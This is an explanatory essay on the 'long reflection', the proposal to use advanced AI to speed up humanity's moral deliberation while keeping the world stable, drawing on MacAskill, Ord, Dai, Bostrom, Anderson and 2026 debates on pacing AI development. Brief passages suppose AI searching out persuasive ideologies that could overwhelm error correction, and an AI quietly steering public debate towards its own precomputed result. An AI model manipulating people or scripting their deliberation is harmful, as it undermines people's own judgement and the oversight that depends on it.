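# Using advanced AI to speed up moral reflection and coordinate humanity's long-term goals

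## What the proposal is and where it came from

The long reflection is a proposed period of safety in which humanity would work out what is valuable before taking steps it cannot reverse, such as settling other star systems. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord developed the idea between 2018 and 2020 and imagined it lasting for centuries at least. A newer version would give much of the thinking to advanced AI, which might finish in years or months, and would keep the world stable in the meantime. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every field, could do the reflecting, but building it could itself be one of the irreversible steps.

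### The problem it answers

Almost every society in recorded history has done things that later generations regard as atrocities, and many of the people responsible thought they were behaving well. The Romans, for example, were proud of having abolished human sacrifice, but they kept slaves and crucified people without realising how much moral progress they still had to make. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, inferred that present-day societies are in much the same position and probably have blind spots too. Intelligence and goodwill are a poor defence. In a 2018 interview excerpted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill gave the example of Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally serious but still defended slavery.

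Williams also argued from the number of ways to go wrong. Suppose a person is 95 per cent confident of each of fifteen propositions: that abortion law is not a moral catastrophe, that the imprisonment rate is not, that the neglect of world poverty is not, and so on. If the propositions are independent, the chance that all fifteen are true is 0.95 to the fifteenth power, or about 46 per cent, so at least one catastrophic error is more likely than not. Some possible errors exclude each other, such as punishing criminals too harshly and punishing them too leniently, which raises the probability of at least one error. Fifteen mutually exclusive errors at 5 per cent each would add up to 75 per cent. Errors with a common source would lower the probability. Since the 5 per cent is only an illustration, the argument supports a substantial probability of grave error but no particular number.

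People have ended mistaken practices on Earth, such as legal slavery, but proponents worry that a future mistake could spread or become entrenched until nobody can end it. Adelstein (2026) points out in *For A Deep Reflection* that if people had left for the stars a few centuries ago, they might have taken slavery with them, and that today they might take factory farming. Even decent people with a slightly wrong theory could lose most of the future's potential value. Adelstein's example comes from population ethics, the study of how to value groups of different sizes. Totalism values a population by its total welfare, while critical-level views add up how far each life rises above or falls below a threshold. If a billion people each have welfare of 0.5 and the threshold is 1, the population's value is plus 500 million under totalism and minus 500 million under the critical-level view. Philosophers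 therefore disagree about whether filling galaxies with such lives would be very good or very bad.

### Moral uncertainty, realism and antirealism

Moral uncertainty is doubt about what is right or good that would remain even if every factual question had an answer. A person who is unsure whether animals matter may stop eating them as a hedge. Williams recommends something similar for whole societies, which he thinks should treat intellectual progress as urgent, save resources, and keep policies flexible so that they can correct a moral error quickly once somebody finds it. This advice already contains much of the idea of the long reflection.

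Moral realists hold that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks or wants, and antirealists deny it. Williams wrote mainly for realists and conceded that an antirealist could reject the worry that a society might be unknowingly doing wrong, since there would be no independent truths for it to be wrong about. Adelstein disagrees, arguing that people can still regret a choice by their own standards, just as someone who thinks beauty is subjective can still expect to make a more beautiful garden by thinking first. That reply seems right, but it changes the purpose of reflection. Realists reflect to discover moral truths, so a good method is one that finds them. For an antirealist, reflection is a way of working out what one would care about with more knowledge and time, and the choice of method may partly determine the answer.

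### Letting the machine find the goal, 2004 to 2014

The idea of using AI for this work is older than the long reflection. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asked what goal to give a machine powerful enough to remake the world when its builders had no reason to trust their own values. He proposed that it act on what humanity would want if it knew more, thought faster and had grown further together. For example, if someone asks for box A because they think it contains a diamond, a friend who knows the diamond is in box B would understand that they want box B. Where people's wishes diverged or their future choices were unpredictable, he wanted the AI to leave the options open. The reflection would take place inside the AI's model of human minds, so nobody would have to live through it.

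Yudkowsky ranked the choice of a goal midway in theoretical difficulty. He thought keeping a well-specified goal fixed while an AI rewrote itself was relatively straightforward in theory, and the hard part was designing a framework for goals that would not automatically wipe out humanity. For instance, an AI trained to make people smile might end up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He also warned that arguments about what the goal should be were a fun distraction.

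Ten years later, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, named the general strategy "indirect normativity". In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) started from the observation that "we may not know what we truly want", even though a superintelligence that surpassed all its rivals would shape the future according to the values its designers gave it. Under indirect normativity, designers specify a method for finding the goal instead of the goal itself. Extrapolated volition is one such method. *Superintelligence 14*, a reading guide to the book, describes the strategy as outsourcing the hard intellectual work to the AI. It also lists an alternative, augmentation, in which designers start with a creature whose motives are already acceptable and make it smarter.

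Yudkowsky and Bostrom asked what goals to give an AI, while MacAskill and Ord asked what a whole civilisation should do with its time.

### The long reflection and Ord's three stages

MacAskill set out the long reflection in two podcast interviews in 2018, both of which MichaelA quotes at length. People with different values want different futures, and he was looking for an aim that all of them could support. He suggested that reflection itself might be that aim. Humanity would first bring the risk of extinction close to zero, then have perhaps 10 billion people debate what is of value for 10,000 years, with as little as possible decided in advance. He argued that this is a short time for a civilisation that may last for billions of years. Ten thousand years out of one billion is one part in 100,000, or about seven hours of an eighty-year life.

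He already favoured having AI systems do moral philosophy, offer arguments and perhaps create new moral experiences for people to learn from, while people kept judging right and wrong themselves or handed that judgement over gradually. He said it would be "quite a reckless thing to do" to tell obedient AI systems to work out what is right and then do it, though he is sympathetic to moral realism.

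Others soon proposed their own durations, and the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Long reflection* collects most of them. Hilary Greaves and colleagues proposed one in a research agenda for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, and Wei Dai, who writes on AI and philosophy, proposed another. Ord published his book *The Precipice* in 2020 and returned to the question in a comment under Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026).

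| Who | When | Proposed length |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill | January 2018 | 10,000 years |
| MacAskill | September 2018 | perhaps a million years |
| Greaves and colleagues | 2019 | perhaps tens of thousands of years |
| Wei Dai | 2019 | thousands or millions of years |
| Ord | 2020 | centuries or more |
| Ord | 2026 | ideally thousands of years, with millions as an upper bound |

The spread is less alarming than it looks because the figures measure different things. MacAskill's are for how long a delay the stakes would justify. Ord's upper bound is the point at which waiting would begin to lose an appreciable share of the future. His "thousands of years" comes closest to an estimate of how long the reflection itself would take, since he reasons from the moral progress of the past three thousand years, much of it made by small and scattered groups.

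*The Precipice* places the long reflection second in a three-stage strategy. The first stage is reaching existential security, a state in which the risk of extinction or permanent ruin is low and stays low. In the third, humanity fulfils its potential. *What is existential security* reproduces a passage in which Ord explains precisely what it means for risk to stay low. At a constant risk of 1 per cent per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, only about 5 per cent of the time it has already survived. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century (1 per cent, then 0.9, then 0.81), the chance of never suffering a catastrophe would be about 90 per cent, however many centuries passed. A constant risk could also be acceptable if it were tiny. A risk of one in 100 trillion per year adds up to roughly 1 per cent over a trillion years.

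In Ord's middle stage, ordinary life and most progress would continue, and he compares the period to the Renaissance. People could act before they finished reflecting, as long as they had enough confidence in the broad direction before each step that might be irreversible. Ord thinks critics such as Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, are attacking a ban on all new technology that neither he nor MacAskill proposed. A harder problem, noted in the EA Forum entry, is that the stages may not be fully separable. Reaching existential security could itself require irreversible decisions about world government or human enhancement, which people would want to reflect on first.

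### Viatopia

In January 2026 MacAskill proposed a broader target, viatopia, and the long reflection is one form it could take. *Viatopia*, an essay he wrote for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to superintelligence, defines the term as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". MacAskill thinks societies can recognise a good intermediate state without knowing their final goal, just as a teenager with no career in mind can see that an education will help.

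MacAskill sets the idea against two others. Utopianism means choosing an ideal final state and aiming for it. Utopias from Plato onwards look dystopian to later readers, and there is no reason to expect better of a design drawn up today. The opposite approach is to fix the most urgent problems one at a time, which Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering and Kevin Kelly calls protopianism. MacAskill has more respect for this approach, but he doubts that it can cope with many huge problems arriving together. For instance, it offers no way to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security.

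To say what a way station needs, MacAskill borrows from John Rawls, the political philosopher, who used the term primary goods for things that rational people want whatever else they want. The equivalents for a society would include:

- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological capability
- enough coordination to avoid war and other destructive competition
- the ability to gain from trade
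- very low catastrophic risk

He adds a provisional list of conditions that help a society steer: open options, people able and willing to examine their values, debate in which better arguments win over time, decision procedures that help people get what they value, and enough stability to protect the other conditions.

MacAskill (2026) gives a numerical test in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, a posting of the same essay with footnotes. A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of having the best feasible outcome for certain, where "best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go from here. A society with a 50 per cent chance of that outcome and a 50 per cent chance of a future with no value would just pass. If there were also a 10 per cent chance of a future as bad as the best one is good, the chance of the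 best would have to rise to 60 per cent.

In a comment on the essay, David Mathers asked why people who have always been bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. The objection is weak for goods such as low catastrophic risk, which almost any plan needs, but stronger for the steering conditions. "Better arguments win" gives no guidance until people agree on which arguments are better, and Wei Dai replied that they strongly disagree about this. Mathers also noticed that the essay contained no warning about concentrated power. MacAskill discussed that subject the following month in an interview with Rob Wiblin, where he argued for spreading power widely because any single ruler probably has the wrong moral views and would hear too little disagreement to correct them. He compared the aim to the US Constitutional Convention, which fixed a process for deciding and left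 the outcomes open.

### Two separate claims

The AI version of the proposal combines two claims, and either could be true without the other.

One claim behind the proposal is that AI can shorten moral reflection. Adelstein expects that AI-assisted reflection might at some point achieve more in a few years than humans could in a thousand, because computing keeps getting cheaper and models keep improving. MacAskill likewise thinks the reflection might take little calendar time, given how much cognitive work superintelligence could supply. Both arguments depend on thinking being the main thing in short supply, and Wei Dai suspects that it is not. He lists human flaws including overconfidence, status-seeking and a weakness for plausible bad arguments, and doubts that more hours of thought would fix them, even with an AI's help.

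The other claim is that the world can stay on a coordinated course during the deliberation and after it. A single government or company that acted early could settle the matter for everyone, and even a good conclusion would achieve little if nobody carried it out. Arel (2025), in *Is Optimal Reflection Competitive with Extinction Risk Reduction?*, argues that the course must be very hard to reverse, or any success will erode over the very long term. Arel would make a process for choosing values permanent but leave the values themselves open.

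Compressing moral reflection makes part of the coordination problem easier, because it is easier to hold rival powers to a truce for three years than for 10,000. It doesn't help with the period afterwards, which is just as long either way. The same AI could also bring forward the dangerous decisions that ought to wait for reflection, by causing an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up its own development and packs decades of technical progress into a few years. It therefore matters whether moral thinking speeds up as much as the technology does.

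### The decisions it requires

Anyone who wanted to carry out the proposal would have to settle the following, roughly in this order:

1. Whether to reflect before building superintelligence or with its help. Ord meant the long reflection to come before; MacAskill describes viatopia as a goal for the transition itself.
2. Which parts of moral deliberation to hand to machines, given that some may depend on experience or on public acceptance that cannot be hurried.
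3. Which idealising procedure to use, that is, which rule for getting from the values people have now to those they would hold with more knowledge, time and skill. The choice matters more if different people's reflection would lead to different places.
4. How to test whether an AI reasons well about questions that no experiment or formal proof can settle.
5. How to bring the results to people so that they grasp the reasons and do not simply take the machine's word.
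6. How to divide the future among moral views that still disagree at the end.
7. How to keep the world on course without making its remaining mistakes permanent.
8. Whether people or AI systems have the final say. Some provisional answer has to be in place from the start, because somebody must take the other seven decisions.

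## Whether to reflect before building superintelligence or with its help

Ord and MacAskill now differ on when superintelligence would come relative to the reflection. In a 2026 reply to Wei Dai, Ord wrote that he had pictured the reflection coming first and thought MacAskill had too. In MacAskill's viatopia, however, much of the reflection could happen with superintelligent help. Waiting is easier to reverse, since a society can still build superintelligence later but may be unable to undo building it.

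Ord favours waiting because getting to superintelligence is dangerous, and a well-managed world could reflect without running that risk. It could instead develop "lots of narrower and safer tools", such as Wikipedia, theorem provers (programs that help to construct or check mathematical proofs) and the mathematics program Mathematica. Meanwhile it would hold back any technology that might end humanity until people were sure that the risk was low, had found a safer version or had established that the risk was unavoidable. The tools he names are modest by the standards of 2026. Much existing AI falls between Mathematica and superintelligence, and Ord does not say how narrow a tool must be.

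### Dai's case for correcting people first

Dai also wants to wait, though not mainly to give people more time to think. In *The Long (Self-)Correction* he argues that people are too flawed to build powerful AI safely, to oversee it or to have their values copied into it. He lists eight flaws:

- People have no workable moral theory. Judging acts by their results, by rules or by the character behind them all leads to serious problems.
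- They are bad at philosophy and at long-range strategy.
- They do not realise how bad they are at either.
- Morality in practice is partly a status game, and in most places careful philosophy counts against a player.
- Much of what people want, such as power and prestige, they can only get at other people's expense, and those who plan for the long term rarely discuss this openly.
- They are easy to manipulate through flattery, hero worship or a plausible argument.
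- Nobody understands what philosophy is well enough to know how to fix these faults, even in principle.
- People underestimate how the problems interlock, so they trust partial solutions, such as making AI obedient or making sure the right people win the race to build it.

Dai picked these flaws because they seem hard to fix even with AI assistance or enhanced intelligence. He says little about why, but the reasons are easy to infer. Someone who can't tell a sound philosophical argument from a merely persuasive one gains little from an assistant that quickly produces many arguments. An overconfident person will stop asking questions too early, and a person who wants status will use the assistant to compete for it. Dai also doubts that AI would be good at philosophy.

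He is hopeful because people have made some progress against these flaws over a very long time, for reasons he calls mysterious. If they preserve the conditions that allowed this progress, and give nobody the power to derail it permanently, it may continue until they can justify reshaping the universe.

Readers of the post disputed parts of the list. Dai's main evidence for overconfidence includes FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder wanted to give his fortune to good causes. When it collapsed, customers lost access to their money. One commenter replied that FTX looked like fraud and bad incentives, which are much more ordinary failings. The commenter also suggested that societies may have a good reason to give philosophers low status, because somebody has to get things done.

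Another commenter asked how anyone would know when humans were safe. I think this is the hardest question for Dai, since he criticises AI pause proposals for not saying how long the pause should last or what it is for. He gives a purpose for his own plan but no recognisable end point. The plan also relies on people who are bad at strategy to maintain a restriction for a very long time, and he admits that it may fail.

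### Ord's reply and what they still dispute

Ord agreed with much of this and called the long reflection and the self-correction parts of the same thing. He would add scientific work to it, because people also need to learn what is physically achievable and what each route would require them to give up. He was less sure about the claim that humans are bad at philosophy, because he could not see how to make it meaningful when there is no better philosopher to compare them with.

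Their real disagreement is over existential security. Ord wants to achieve it first, so humanity would "put out the current fires", build good defences against new ones, and then settle down to think. Dai believes that security can come only when the correction is largely finished. Even with every other danger under control, people could ruin the future as thoroughly as a war could, either by talking themselves into bad values and never getting out, or by declaring the job done too early because they were all overconfident.

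Ord accepts that such traps may exist but expects them to take hold slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. He also wants the reflection to have no formal structure. Philosophy has made progress without one so far, and there would be no founding design whose errors could ruin the reflection.

That record comes from a world without persuasive AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) warn that advanced AI could search for ideologies that spread well whether or not they are true, which might overwhelm the usual ways of correcting error. If they are right, Ord's view that traps develop slowly is most likely to hold if the reflection also restricts the AI tools people use to persuade each other. Dai's view is also awkward, because if security has to wait for the correction, humanity must get through a very long correction without security.

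### Decisions that may not wait

The case for reflecting with AI starts from the possibility that there won't be time to reflect without it. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total thinking done by AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as the human total. This has little effect on overall research while AI does only a small share of it, but once AI's contribution rivals the human one, total research effort starts to grow at roughly AI's rate. They conclude that a century's worth of technical progress would probably happen in less than a decade.

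To show how this would affect decisions, they imagine the century after 1925 squeezed into ten years. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within a day, their course "would have been quite different and filled with far more risks". One could also picture a century of normal length in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

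AI advisers would help, but people would still have to absorb the advice, and institutions would still follow their own schedules. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the agency must give at least 15 days' public notice.

Some of the decisions, such as how to divide up other star systems, would also be very hard to reverse. Accelerating ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99 per cent of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun gives off in a minute. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that settled star systems may be easier to defend than to attack. If so, whoever arrived first could keep them indefinitely, and people who finished deliberating ten years after the probes were launched would be too late to influence the division.

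They also argue that humanity can't just make superintelligence safe and leave every other problem to it. Some dangers, such as new weapons, may arrive before superintelligence does, and slow institutions need years to reform. Agreements to share power have to be made before the intelligence explosion, presumably because the eventual winner would have little reason to sign one afterwards.

All this is a good reason to prepare early and use AI advice if an intelligence explosion is coming anyway, but not a reason to start one. When technology advances faster than human judgement, people can try to speed up their judgement or slow down the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly discuss how to cope with the speed. Which option is realistic depends on how close the explosion is and whether anyone can delay it.

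### The pace of AI research in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that Claude was writing 80 per cent of the company's code and proposing research directions, Semafor reported. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building its successors.

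Independent tests have had more mixed results. In his newsletter, *Import AI 467*, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described a trial based on two research papers that were not yet public. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each paper and asked the papers' human authors to grade its answers like conference submissions. The authors rejected both. Claude handled the engineering well, but it settled early on a narrow line of research, did not respond to feedback about its experiments and had difficulty abandoning a failing approach.

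Two papers are a tiny sample, and models have improved since. Clark also reported that OpenAI had used an unreleased model to solve ten open problems in mathematics and computer science, and that Claude Opus 4.7 had rebuilt a piece of software in 14 hours for $251, a task that would have taken a person 2 to 17 weeks.

The unevenness matters as much as the speed in deciding whether to reflect before building superintelligence or with its help. The models' engineering skill speeds up technology, but their tendency to stick to bad lines of inquiry is a serious fault in philosophy. If later models have the same strengths and weaknesses, anyone who plans to reflect with AI will face dangerous inventions before getting trustworthy help with ethics.

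Many of the people building these systems want a way to slow down. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, warned that automated research could push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed for deliberate pacing, though they did not ask for a pause.

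*Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying he believed no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Alignment is the problem of making AI reliably pursue what people intend. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September.

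Amodei proposes putting outside evaluators inside every leading company, setting common limits among democratic countries, and then trying to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. He thinks an extra year or two, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, and he welcomes the time it would give the public to deliberate. That is about a thousandth of the time Ord would like for a long reflection. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wants the law to set speed limits that prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Mowshowitz objected in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence and encouraging others to race too.

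A statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, is closer to Ord's order. It calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. The newsletter of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) reported that more than 50,000 people had signed it. Unlike Dai's correction, the proposed ban has a stated end point, but a society could meet both conditions without having thought about what it wants superintelligence for.

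Any of these plans would face the obstacles described in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026): competition at home and with China, the profit motive and resistance from President Trump. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that a slowdown in the United States would also slow China, because Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones and could steal American methods. This weakens the objection about competition with China, but a US slowdown would not stop China, and the effect becomes less reliable the longer the slowdown lasts.

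### What waiting costs

Delay alone would waste very little of the whole future, which is why Ord's upper bound runs to millions of years. If lost time were the only drawback and the future lasted a billion years, a thousand-year wait would be worthwhile even if it raised the chance of a good outcome by only slightly more than one in a million.

The danger of something going wrong during the wait matters much more. Suppose building superintelligence now has an 80 per cent chance of turning out well, and each century of waiting carries a 1 per cent risk of permanent catastrophe. Waiting is better only if the chance of avoiding catastrophe during the wait, multiplied by the chance of success afterwards, is more than 80 per cent.

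| Length of wait | Chance of getting through it | Chance of success needed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 99.9% | 80.1% |
| 100 years | 99% | 80.8% |
| 1,000 years | 90.4% | 88.5% |
| 10,000 years | 36.6% | more than 100%, so impossible |

The numbers are invented, but they show why Ord puts existential security first. If the risk fell steadily, as in his example, even an endless wait would require a success rate of only about 88 per cent. They also show when Dai's position makes sense. Someone who thinks superintelligence built today has only a 30 per cent chance of going well could accept a 10,000-year wait at the constant risk if the correction raised that chance to 82 per cent.

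The calculation is very different for people alive now, because all of them would probably die during a thousand-year reflection. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only their interests and compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". The condition is ordinary ageing and disease. In his simplest model, building it raises average life expectancy even if the chance of catastrophe is as high as 97 per cent. For example, if a person with 40 years left would live another 1,400 if superintelligence went well, a 3 per cent chance of that is worth 42 years on average, slightly more than the 40 that are certain.

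Few people would accept that gamble, and Bostrom does not recommend it. In his fuller models, safety can improve over time and extra years can be worth less to someone who already has many. For many parameter settings, the best plan is to move quickly until the technology is nearly ready and then pause briefly before full deployment, although he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. He notes in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he left out the effect on humanity's long-term survival, which would matter to any overall judgement. The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström, who at 58 might hope to benefit, still finds the paper's conclusion abhorrent and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65.

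Bostrom's argument also depends on how much of the medical benefit requires superintelligence. A commenter on Dai's post suggested that supporters of a pause describe a level of AI at which the world could comfortably stop, with existing models still producing cures and raising incomes. People alive now would lose much less by waiting if narrower systems could cure most diseases, but if only superintelligence could do so, a long reflection would require billions of people to give up a chance of much longer lives for the sake of people who do not yet exist.

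### What should decide the order

A decision-maker would first need to know whether all developers would comply with a halt. Waiting is a real option if inspectors can reliably detect forbidden training. Otherwise, a reckless rival could continue in secret and might build superintelligence while the careful countries wait. Amodei's embedded evaluators would provide useful evidence about detection, since a company that can hide a project from people working in its own offices could also hide it from a foreign government.

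The case for waiting also depends on how much each extra year improves safety. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too simple to teach researchers much about dangerous AI, and he compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. There is a strong case for waiting as long as this research keeps reducing risk by more than the wait adds. If it stops producing useful findings and the remaining problems appear only in more capable systems, the case for proceeding carefully becomes stronger.

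Narrower tools could also test whether Dai's pessimism is justified. Researchers could give officials AI advice on strategic questions whose answers will become known within a few years, then check whether the officials judge better and become more realistic about their own abilities. Good results would suggest that people can improve their thinking without superintelligence. If the officials didn't improve, that would be a reason not to count on superintelligence to help, though a much more capable adviser might succeed where a weak one failed.

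On present evidence, it is better to delay superintelligence, if the major powers can enforce a delay, and to reflect first with the tools that already exist. The labs' own scientists doubt that they can safely continue at full speed, and AI is best at the kinds of research that add to the danger. This supports a delay of years, renewed for as long as it keeps reducing the risk, but not a commitment now to thousands of years, which would need a level of security nobody has achieved. Bostrom's plan of pausing just before superintelligence would give researchers the most informative models to study, but it would also leave the least room for error. Once AI can do most AI research, the last stretch might take only months, and the labs would have to stop when they had the most to lose by stopping.

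## Which parts of moral deliberation can be sped up

A pause of a few years would be long enough for a long reflection only if machines did most of the reflecting, far faster than people can. More computation would speed up the thinking, but people also find out what is wrong with a moral decision by living with it, and nobody knows how to speed that up.

### Seven kinds of work

Moral deliberation involves at least seven kinds of work, and computation helps with some much more than others.

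| Part of deliberation | Does more computation shorten it? | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding arguments | Yes, greatly | Judging which arguments are good |
| Checking consistency | Yes, greatly | Deciding which of two conflicting beliefs to give up |
| Settling factual disputes | Yes, if the evidence already exists | Gathering new evidence |
| Imagining unfamiliar lives | Partly, since AI can produce vivid accounts quickly | Reading, watching and absorbing them |
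| Living under new arrangements | No, unless simulation can replace it | Waiting for effects that take years to appear |
| Hearing from those affected | Partly, since AI can interview and translate for millions at once | Working out what one thinks and daring to say it |
| Changing minds and institutions | Very little | Breaking habits, passing laws, raising new generations |

The debate over slavery included all seven, and historians know enough about it to see where the delays were. Most of the delay came after people had found the main arguments, so an AI that produced arguments would have saved little time. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown argues that it took no great insight to see that treating a person as a thing is wrong, and that almost every moral system had called slavery unnatural. Many people in eighteenth-century Britain were horrified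 to learn about the slave trade and then did nothing. Campaigners founded their abolition society in 1787, Parliament ended the British trade in 1807, and another ten years passed before activists began to seek freedom for people who were already enslaved.

Checking consistency could have helped more. The French philosopher Condorcet believed that slavery and the denial of equal rights to women both violated people's rights. He wanted women to have equal rights immediately, yet his plan for ending slavery would have kept most people born into it in his day enslaved for decades. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics podcast episode *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, blames bias for the difference. A machine could have found the inconsistency in seconds, but it could not have ensured that Condorcet resolved it the right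 way, since he could also have become consistent by making women wait.

AI could have sped up only part of the work of settling the factual disputes. Slaveholders wrote volumes claiming that slaves were better off than wage workers in the North. Anderson answers that a steady stream of people escaped northward, while no free workers travelled south asking to be enslaved. An AI with access to the records could have made this point very quickly, but the evidence existed only because people had risked their lives to escape.

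### The case for large compression

Wei Dai, despite his pessimism about human philosophy, has suggested that AI might speed up philosophical and strategic thinking much more than science and technology. Philosophers apparently don't have to wait for experimental results, as scientists often do. He offered this as a passing thought and was not sure what followed from it. If he is right, people could become wiser before dangerous technologies are invented, which would remove much of the worry about how fast decisions will have to be made.

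Mathematics is some evidence for his idea, because it also needs no experiments and AI has already solved open problems in it. But philosophical arguments are harder to check than mathematical proofs, and philosophers can disagree about one for centuries after everyone has understood it. Even if AI could write a million arguments in a day, they wouldn't settle anything unless someone could tell which were sound.

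The same difficulty limits the comparison with science. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, an AI system that made rapid progress on predicting protein shapes by testing far more hypotheses than human scientists could. An AI could search through moral theories in a similar way. However, AlphaFold's developers could score its predictions against shapes that laboratories had already measured, whereas a moral theory has to be scored against people's moral judgements, which may themselves need correcting.

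An online commenter has made a bolder argument. An AI that kept the world safe while people deliberated would have to block influences that spoil human reflection, such as wars and perhaps mass manipulation, but not those that improve it, such as good arguments. To tell them apart, it would need to understand how people's values ought to develop. An AI that understood this well enough could calculate much of the outcome directly, with less suffering and waste than centuries of real debate. The commenter suggested calling such a calculation a "Hard Reflection".

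Suppose someone complains that they have less influence on the reflection just because they hate posting on Facebook. If the AI corrects for this and every similar unfairness, it steers the debate towards a result it could have worked out alone, and the participants are more like actors following a script. If it doesn't, people who enjoy social media could have more influence over the long-term future.

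An AI could protect moral deliberation from some dangers more easily than from others. It could prevent a nuclear war without having a theory of value, just as a chess arbiter can stop players from cheating without knowing who would have won. Manipulation is harder to police because no agreed rule separates it from persuasion. An AI would need a great deal of moral understanding to tell them apart, and an AI with that much understanding could plausibly calculate the outcome of the deliberation directly. Anyone who doubts that AI can do that therefore also has reason to hesitate before letting it referee the debate.

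### The case for lived experience

In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), Anderson names two ways to discover better norms. One is to reduce bias, and the other is to run experiments in living, in which people try different rules for treating one another and see whether they can accept the results. She rejects the idea that people can discover morality just by thinking hard.

The idea comes from the American philosopher John Dewey. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, he thought arguments could at best make a value judgement plausible as a hypothesis. To test it, people had to act on it and see whether they valued the consequences as they had expected. If Dewey was right, philosophy also has to wait for experiments, and Dai's contrast with science mostly disappears.

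In support of this, Anderson points out that people often regret major decisions even after thinking carefully with all the information available. She concludes that philosophers' thought experiments deserve even less trust, because nobody expects to face the cases they describe. An AI might deliberate much better than a person, but it would still need to predict how people would feel after years of living with the result.

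The end of slavery shows how such predictions can fail. Haiti, Jamaica and the United States all had to work out what free labour would mean in practice, and the freed people fought over the terms. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014) argues that their participation won them more freedom than many white abolitionists' arguments from principle would have given them. This fits Brown's account, in which nearly all the abolitionists expected freed people to go on working much as before and took little interest in what enslaved people wanted for themselves. If the abolitionists had reasoned faster from the same premises, they would only have reached the same inadequate plan sooner.

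In *Précis of The Ethical Project* (2012), Philip Kitcher, a philosopher at Columbia University, describes ethics as a social technology that people have been developing for tens of thousands of years, originally to cope with their failure to respond to one another's needs. He finds no moments of sudden insight in its history. John Woolman, an early Quaker opponent of slavery, felt uneasy after drawing up a contract for the sale of a woman, but he became confident that slavery was wrong only after long discussions with other people, including its defenders.

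Kitcher also compares ethics with transport. Cars solved one problem and created others, so people needed better roads, traffic signals and insurance. If moral change works the same way, some questions will not come up until people have lived with the answers to earlier ones. An AI would have to foresee the new questions as well as answer the existing ones.

Kitcher thinks moral progress could be faster. In *Afterthoughts. Reply to Comments* (Kitcher, 2012), he writes that people have typically made moral progress blindly and could learn to be more systematic. Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress* reports his view that the abolition of slavery and the expansion of women's opportunities took unnecessarily long, while acceptance of same-sex relationships came notably faster. He thinks a better method could have sped up the slow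 cases.

Kitcher's method is an inclusive conversation in which people have their facts right, know what others want and understand how those wants might change through discussion. AI could help with all of that. But Kitcher also expects participants to change their own wishes in response to other people's, and then to consider how third parties would react, how others would judge those reactions, and so on. AI might trace these reactions much further than a person could, but participants would still have to change their wishes themselves.

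### Finding an answer and winning the argument

Moral discovery may take less time than history suggests, because the historical record includes the time people spent resisting the answer. One of Kitcher's critics, quoted by Kellogg (2022) in a review of *Moral Progress*, calls much of moral progress "a history of power" rather than of conversation. Kellogg's main example is women's suffrage. Virginia Minor tried to register to vote in St Louis in 1872, and the Supreme Court ruled against her. American women won a constitutional right to vote only in 1920, after their work during the First World War had undercut the claim that they were too fragile. Hardly anyone would say it took those 48 years to think of the case for letting women vote.

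Moral reflection that only had to find the right answer might skip most social struggle, though Anderson would reply that the struggle is part of how people find the answer. Powerful people tend to assume that everyone accepts the rules that suit them, and strikes, boycotts and escapes show them that others do not. Moody-Adams's *Making Space for Justice* likewise treats social movements as sources of moral inquiry as well as political action.

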